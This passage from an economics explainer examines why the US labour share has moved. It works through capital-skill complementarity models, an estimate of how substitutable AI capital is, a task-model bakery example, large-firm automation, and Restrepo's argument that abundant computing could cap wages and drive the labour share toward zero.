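Garga and Olivei looked for the cause by comparing labour shares across detailed US industries from 2019 to 2025, and found a decline in many of them. They then assessed two possible drivers, technological change and firms' market power. Technology had some role in explaining the decline across industries. They found more limited evidence for an increase in market power on its own, but do not rule out that technology lowered the share by raising market power.

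This is evidence against one simple explanation of the post-pandemic years, that firms used the inflation of 2021 and 2022 to widen their margins for reasons unrelated to technology. It is weaker evidence that cheaper capital lowered the labour share, because technological change also includes new software, better organisation and the automation of particular jobs, none of which requires machines to become cheaper. Since the study compares industries, Grossman and Oberfield's warning about wages also applies to it. When an industry adopts new technology, its labour share may fall by more or less than the economy's does once wages have adjusted.

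In the theory of cheaper capital, competition among investors keeps the return on capital at what savers require, so capital's share rises because firms use more capital, not because each dollar of it earns more. But Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the rate of return in US nonfinancial corporations was high by historical standards up to early 2026 and had shifted upwards after the pandemic. A higher return fits better with rising profits, or with Lawrence's idea that capital has become scarce relative to what workers can do. If capital is scarce, heavy investment should eventually lower the return and raise the labour share again, but investment by the same dominant firms need not do so if the cause is market power.

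## Different machines, different workers, different tasks

A model with a single elasticity of substitution between capital and labour combines warehouses, lathes and servers into one input, and surgeons and parcel packers into another. Such a model can describe how income is divided between the owners of capital and all workers. Cheaper machines also change how pay is divided among workers and which jobs need a worker. Both effects can be large even when the labour share barely changes.

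### Skilled workers and equipment

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital‐skill Complementarity and Inequality*, divided labour into skilled hours $h$, worked by people with a college degree, and unskilled hours $u$. Their production function nests one combination of inputs inside another. Equipment $k_e$ and skilled hours first form a bundle $b$. The bundle then combines with unskilled hours, and structures $k_s$ enter with a fixed exponent:

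$$b = \left[a\,k_e^{\frac{\sigma_h-1}{\sigma_h}} + (1-a)\,h^{\frac{\sigma_h-1}{\sigma_h}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_h-1}}$$

$$y = z\,k_s^{\alpha}\left[m\,u^{\frac{\sigma_u-1}{\sigma_u}} + (1-m)\,b^{\frac{\sigma_u-1}{\sigma_u}}\right]^{\frac{(1-\alpha)\sigma_u}{\sigma_u-1}}$$

Here $a$ and $m$ are weights, $\sigma_h$ is the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour, and $\sigma_u$ is the elasticity between the bundle and unskilled labour. Krusell and colleagues estimated $\sigma_h$ at 0.67 and $\sigma_u$ at 1.67 from US data for 1963 to 1992. Equipment therefore replaces unskilled workers much more easily than skilled ones, a pattern called capital-skill complementarity.

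To see what is lost by using a single σ, suppose 18 per cent of income goes to equipment, 10 per cent to structures, and 36 per cent each to skilled and unskilled workers. Equipment then increases by 10 per cent, while hours worked and structures stay the same.

| | Share of income before | Share of income after | Change in hourly pay or rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 36.0% | 36.7% | +3.8% |
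| Unskilled workers | 36.0% | 35.7% | +0.9% |
| Equipment | 18.0% | 17.5% | −10.0% |
| Structures | 10.0% | 10.0% | +1.7% |

In this example, skilled pay rises four times as fast as unskilled pay, and the labour share rises by half a point. An economist who looked only at the labour share would conclude that capital and labour are mild complements and miss the difference in pay growth. Unskilled workers still gain because the extra output raises demand for their work. With the shares in this example, their pay would fall only if $\sigma_u$ were above 10.

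The pay gap, or skill premium, is the ratio of skilled to unskilled hourly pay. If the productivity of an hour of each kind does not change, its growth rate $\hat\pi$ is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma_u}(\hat u - \hat h) + \theta\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_h}-\frac{1}{\sigma_u}\right)(\hat k_e - \hat h),$$

where hats mark growth rates and $\theta$ is equipment's share of what equipment and skilled workers earn together. The first term is the effect of supply: more graduates lower the premium. The second is the effect of complementarity, and it raises the premium whenever equipment grows faster than skilled hours.

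Suppose skilled hours grow by 2 per cent a year, unskilled hours stay constant, equipment grows by 8 per cent and $\theta$ is a third. The growing supply of skilled hours lowers the skill premium by 1.2 per cent a year and complementarity raises it by 1.8 per cent, so it grows by 0.6 per cent. If equipment grew only as fast as skilled hours, the premium would fall by 1.2 per cent. Falling equipment prices let the stock grow by 8 per cent a year without a matching rise in saving.

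Krusell and colleagues found that changes in the measured inputs alone could account for most of the variation in the US skill premium over 30 years. Part of this fit comes from their method, which chooses parameters to match the ratio of the skilled wage bill to the unskilled one. Dividing this ratio by relative hours gives the premium. The fit also depends on the capital data. A sensitivity analysis with the same main title, *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, found that other measures of the capital stock imply skill premiums that look little like the actual ones.

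In a working version of their re-estimate, Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021) gave the model a harder test by keeping its original parameters and extending the data beyond the original sample, to 2019. By then the US stock of equipment was more than 80 times its 1963 level. The quality-adjusted relative price of equipment had fallen by 6.6 per cent a year since 1992, compared with 4.3 per cent before. The model's predictions tracked the rise in the skill premium until the early 2000s and its slower growth after that, but missed the pickup in the last few years of the sample.

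The same exercise predicted the labour share badly. The model put it at about 78 per cent in 2019, up from an average of 69, but the actual share had fallen. The model erred because, as the example above shows, when $\sigma_h$ is low, a large increase in equipment raises skilled pay so much that labour's total share rises. Using all the data to 2019, Ohanian and colleagues estimated elasticities of 0.76 and 1.76, but the model's labour share still ended 2 to 4 points too high.

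The published version, *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2023), reports very little change in the elasticities when equipment is a single aggregate, but much stronger complementarity when ICT capital replaces it. The model still closely accounts for wage inequality, so capital-skill complementarity is a good explanation of which workers gained. It does not explain the three-point fall in the labour share since 2000, which the model misses.

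The pattern also does not hold in every industry. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the same model separately for 53 US industries and found complementarity in 44 of them. The estimated elasticities ranged from about 0.2 to perfect substitution.

### Adding AI to the bundle

Luduvice and Pinheiro add a third layer. Call the combination of skilled hours and equipment $x$, and AI capital $k_a$. The skilled bundle becomes

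$$b = \left[(1-v)\,x^{\frac{\sigma_a-1}{\sigma_a}} + v\,k_a^{\frac{\sigma_a-1}{\sigma_a}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_a-1}}.$$

They estimate $\sigma_a$ at 0.89, so AI and the combination of skilled labour and equipment are complements, though the estimate is not far from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. Skilled labour and equipment are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.24, while the skilled bundle and unskilled labour are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.7. The weight $v$, which is AI's share of the skilled bundle's income, is 2.4 per cent. AI's share of the whole economy's income is 1.3 per cent in the version of the model they use for simulations.

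Halving the price of AI capital raises the AI stock by 89 per cent and output by 1 per cent in the long run. The skill premium rises from 1.82 to 1.85. Skilled workers' consumption rises by 1.8 per cent and unskilled workers' by 0.4 per cent.

The size of the output gain depends mostly on the input's 1.3 per cent share of income. Halving the input's price saves 0.65 per cent of output even if nobody buys more of it. The elasticity affects the rest of the gain, and would matter much more if the price fell a hundredfold.

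The gain shrinks to 0.6 per cent when the elasticity $\sigma_a$ is 1.2 and to 0.36 per cent when it is 1.49, although easier substitution normally makes cheaper capital more valuable. The likely reason is that raising the elasticity while holding capital's weight fixed makes AI a much smaller part of the economy before its price falls. In the share formula for a constant elasticity, capital's share is its weight raised to the power σ when the user cost is 1, so a weight of 2.4 per cent gives a share of 3.6 per cent at an elasticity of 0.89 but only 0.4 per cent at 1.49.

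In another experiment, Luduvice and Pinheiro double AI's weight in production instead of halving its price. Output falls by 1.9 per cent because production relies more on an input that the economy has little of. They liken this to chief executives pushing AI into wider use. A firm that was free to keep its old methods would do so, so the experiment represents a mandate rather than technical progress. When they double the weight and halve the price together, output does not change.

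AI's small share also limits how much a tax on AI could raise. A tax on AI capital income after depreciation raises the most revenue at a rate of about 92 per cent. At that rate, the government's payment to each person rises only from 2.9 to 3.4 per cent of an average worker's income, and output falls by 1.8 per cent.

### What data up to 2024 can show

The estimate uses BEA's computers and peripherals category as a proxy for AI capital because Luduvice and Pinheiro's accelerator price index begins too late. The category excludes software, including AI models.

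The data run from 1963 to 2024, but the equations specific to AI apply only from 2013. The method also needs the following year's figures, so those equations use 11 annual observations. The published standard error implies a range of 0.88 to 0.91 for $\sigma_a$, which is far too narrow for so little data. Resampling the years widens it to between 0.76 and 0.95. None of the 1,500 resampled estimates was above 1, although each search started from a value below 1, on the complements side. In a separate check that fixed the elasticity at a series of values, those above 1 fitted worse.

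The estimate also stays between 0.89 and 0.92 when the AI era starts in 1995, 2000 or 2005 instead of 2013. Luduvice and Pinheiro present this as a sign of stability. It also suggests they measured how computers in general work with skilled people, since the computers of 1995 had almost nothing to do with AI.

Other estimates are also close to 1. Melina and Villa (2025), in *From Servers to Rates*, used quarterly US data from 1980 to mid-2024 and found that ICT capital and labour are mild substitutes. They estimated substitution between ICT and all workers, whereas Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated it between computers and skilled workers and their equipment. If computers complement graduates and replace other workers, an average over all workers could easily be slightly above 1.

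The sample ends just as the scale of investment changed. Korinek and McKelvey, cited in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. More seriously, an elasticity estimated while computers did a certain set of jobs summarises how firms reorganised around those jobs and contains no information about jobs that computers could not yet do.

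Luduvice and Pinheiro also assume that AI enters their estimated model only through the skilled bundle, so it can affect unskilled workers only indirectly. Their finding that these workers are nearly insulated from AI comes from that assumption, as they acknowledge when they list it as one to relax. The estimate of 0.89 is reasonable evidence about hardware like that of the 2010s, but it is close to no evidence about systems that can take over a driver's or a call-centre worker's job.

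### A boundary that moves

In task models, production consists of many tasks, and a firm assigns each one to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. If a task takes $l$ hours of work or $k$ hours of machine time, the firm uses the machine when $Rk < wl$, where $R$ is the hourly rent on the machine and $w$ is the hourly wage. A fall in $R$ lowers the cost of using a machine for every task, and the tasks that labour had done only slightly more cheaply shift to machines.

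A hypothetical bakery must mix, shape and serve each batch of bread. By hand, each task takes one hour of labour, at 20 dollars an hour, and half an hour of machine time for tools. A machine working alone needs 2 hours to mix a batch, 3 to shape it and 8 to serve it, since serving customers is hard for machines. No method lets the bakery swap tools for labour, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero within each task. Every batch needs all three tasks, so σ between tasks is zero too.

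| Rent per machine-hour | Mixing | Shaping | Serving | Cost of a batch | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Machine, $20 | Hand, $25 | Hand, $25 | $70 | 57% |
| $9 | Machine, $18 | Hand, $24.50 | Hand, $24.50 | $67 | 60% |
| $7 | Machine, $14 | Machine, $21 | Hand, $23.50 | $58.50 | 34% |
| $5 | Machine, $10 | Machine, $15 | Hand, $22.50 | $47.50 | 42% |

When the rent falls from 10 to 9 dollars, no task moves from workers to machines, and the labour share rises because σ is below 1. Once the rent falls below 8 dollars, the machine becomes the cheaper way to shape bread, and the labour share drops to little more than half of what it was. The share then rises again until the rent reaches 2.67 dollars, below which the machine is also cheaper for serving.

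The elasticity fitted to this bakery would be 0 for the first price cut, about 3.6 for the cut from 10 to 7 dollars, and 0 again for the last. Each figure correctly describes its own price cut, but none predicts the effect of the next one. A whole economy has thousands of tasks, so its labour share moves more smoothly, but the elasticity still depends on how many tasks are close to the boundary when the price falls. That may be one reason why some estimates of the economy-wide σ are above 1 and others below.

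The switch to machine shaping also saves very little money at first. At a rent of 8 dollars it saves nothing, and at 7 dollars it makes a batch 2.50 dollars, or 4 per cent, cheaper than hand shaping. At either rent it removes half of the remaining hours of work. The bakers who lose those hours can find work again only if the bakery sells far more bread or other employers hire them, and a saving of a few per cent does little to bring about either.

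### Large firms automate first

In the table every bakery switches at the same rent, but in practice the owner also has to redesign the bakery around the new machine, and the redesign costs the same whether the machine shapes a thousand batches a year or a million. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, build a task model around this fixed cost and use it to explain a fact that seems to contradict the idea that cheap capital lowered the labour share. Labour's share of income in US manufacturing fell by about 20 percentage points between the 1980s and 2012, yet the share at the median firm rose from 71 to 74 per cent.

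Suppose automating the shaping of bread costs a firm 50,000 dollars a year on top of machine rent and saves 2.50 dollars a batch. Only bakeries that sell more than 20,000 batches a year will automate. When the rent falls from 10 to 7 dollars, a large chain automates, and its labour share drops from 57 to 34 per cent, excluding the fixed cost. A corner bakery keeps shaping bread by hand, and its labour share rises to 66 per cent because its tools have become cheaper. If the chain has half of all sales, the industry's labour share falls to 50 per cent. The typical bakery's share still rises if there are ten corner bakeries for every chain.

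Hubmer and Restrepo have good evidence that large firms adopt automation technologies first. In a US survey covering 300,000 firms between 2016 and 2018, the largest 1 per cent of firms in a narrowly defined industry were 1.7 times as likely to use these technologies as firms somewhat above the median size, and 3 times as likely to use robots. They also estimate that, among the largest fifth of listed manufacturers, a 1 per cent increase in capital raised output by 0.11 per cent in the 1960s and 70s and by 0.31 per cent after 2000.

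Their calibrated model reproduces the fall in manufacturing's labour share and the roughly unchanged share at the median firm, which they did not target in the calibration. Cheaper capital accounts for most of the fall in manufacturing's labour share. In retail, sales also shifted towards firms with high markups, and this shift explains about 20 per cent of the fall in the labour share and 90 per cent of the rise in concentration.

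These percentages depend on Hubmer and Restrepo's strong assumption that the trends come from only two causes, cheaper capital and easier access to customers. They work out how large each must have been to produce the data, so the effect of a third cause, such as import competition, would be counted as part of one of the two. Capital prices as a whole fell by about two thirds between 1982 and 2012, but their explanation requires a steeper fall for machines that can do what workers were doing. If machines become cheaper only at tasks that machines already do, the labour share can rise, as it did in the bakery when the rent fell from 10 to 9 dollars.

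### When computing can do the whole task

Serving customers stayed with people in the bakery because a machine needed eight hours for it. Now let computing do a task from start to finish, so that an employer can choose between an hour of a person's time and some amount of computing that produces the same result. If $n$ is the computing needed and $p$ its price, no employer will pay more for the hour than

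$$w \le n\,p.$$

Suppose an hour of a translator's work takes 5 accelerator-hours. In October 2025, the contract rate for Nvidia's H100 chip was 1.70 dollars an hour, so a translator could earn at most 8.50 dollars an hour. At the April 2026 rate of 2.40 dollars, the cap was 12 dollars. If the rate then fell by 27 per cent a year, the cap would be about 2.50 dollars after five years.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens when this applies to all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is one study of the transition to such an economy. Restrepo assumes that, with enough computing, AI can do every kind of work that has economic value, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary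 work, which doesn't have to. He suggests crafts and hospitality as examples of supplementary work.

If both premises hold, computing eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and output grows as fast as computing does. An hour of work is then worth the computing needed to replace it. Since that amount is fixed while output keeps growing, labour's share of income goes to zero. But in Restrepo's model, average pay ends up higher than it was before AI could do everything, and then stops growing.

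The translator's cap fell to 2.50 dollars because the price of computing kept falling. In Restrepo's model, that price stops falling when it reaches the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. Once computing can do any job, there is always something worth using it for, and this demand holds up its price and therefore the wage. The same thing happened on a small scale in the shortage of early 2026, when demand for AI raised chip rents and with them the cost of replacing a person.

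A rising price of computing doesn't protect workers for long if the amount needed per task, $n$, is falling. Better software can lower the cap on wages while chip rents go up, just as it can lower the cost of a token. Restrepo's result that wages level off above zero depends on his assumption that $n$ eventually stops falling, but his result for the labour share doesn't.

**Whether computing can do all of a worker's tasks.** Computing caps the pay only for the tasks it can do. Suppose computers can translate but cannot interpret in court. A translator who can do both will move to court interpreting, and her pay will then depend on how many others do the same. In Restrepo's formula, a worker's cap comes from the task within her skills that needs the most computing. For physical work, he treats $n$ as a mixture of computing and energy, and assumes that computers can run whatever machinery the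 job needs. A nurse's cap would also depend on the price of robots, which we can learn little about from accelerator prices.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about $10^{21}$. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, existing computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Total computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and about 2023, or roughly 54 per cent a year. At that pace it would match 8 billion brains in 26 to 37 years. The comparison with brains is crude, and a machine that only translates may need far less computing. Still, by these numbers an economy in which labour's share approaches zero is decades away, while caps on particular tasks can come much sooner. In *Discussion*, their comment on the paper,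 Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe its predictions as being about a world with both abundant computing and AGI, meaning AI that can do all valuable work.

**Work that may never be automated.** Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that most human work may never be important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds. In the model, people keep supplementary tasks because so many of them are available that their pay is below the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If their pay rose to that cost, employers would automate the tasks.

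Restrepo expects that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from an AI doctor that was better than any human one. This is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a live concert, a priest or a football match, where having a person do it is part of what people want. No amount of computing can provide that, so $n$ is infinite and the first premise fails for such work.

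A modest taste of this kind would overturn the result for the labour share. Suppose households always spend 10 per cent of their income on work they want done by people, and all of this money goes to wages. Labour's share then cannot fall below 10 per cent. If it started at 60 per cent, total wages would be back at their old level once output was six times as large, and would then grow as fast as output. Until then, workers would be worse off than before, unless they also earned wages for work that computers can do.

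In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018), Hubmer found that people spend relatively more on labour-intensive services as they grow richer, so demand for human work should grow with income. But the paper's household data cover 1980 to 2015, when machines could not do most of that work. Someone who pays for a restaurant meal may value the waiter's company or may only want the food brought to the table, and household spending data do not distinguish between the two.
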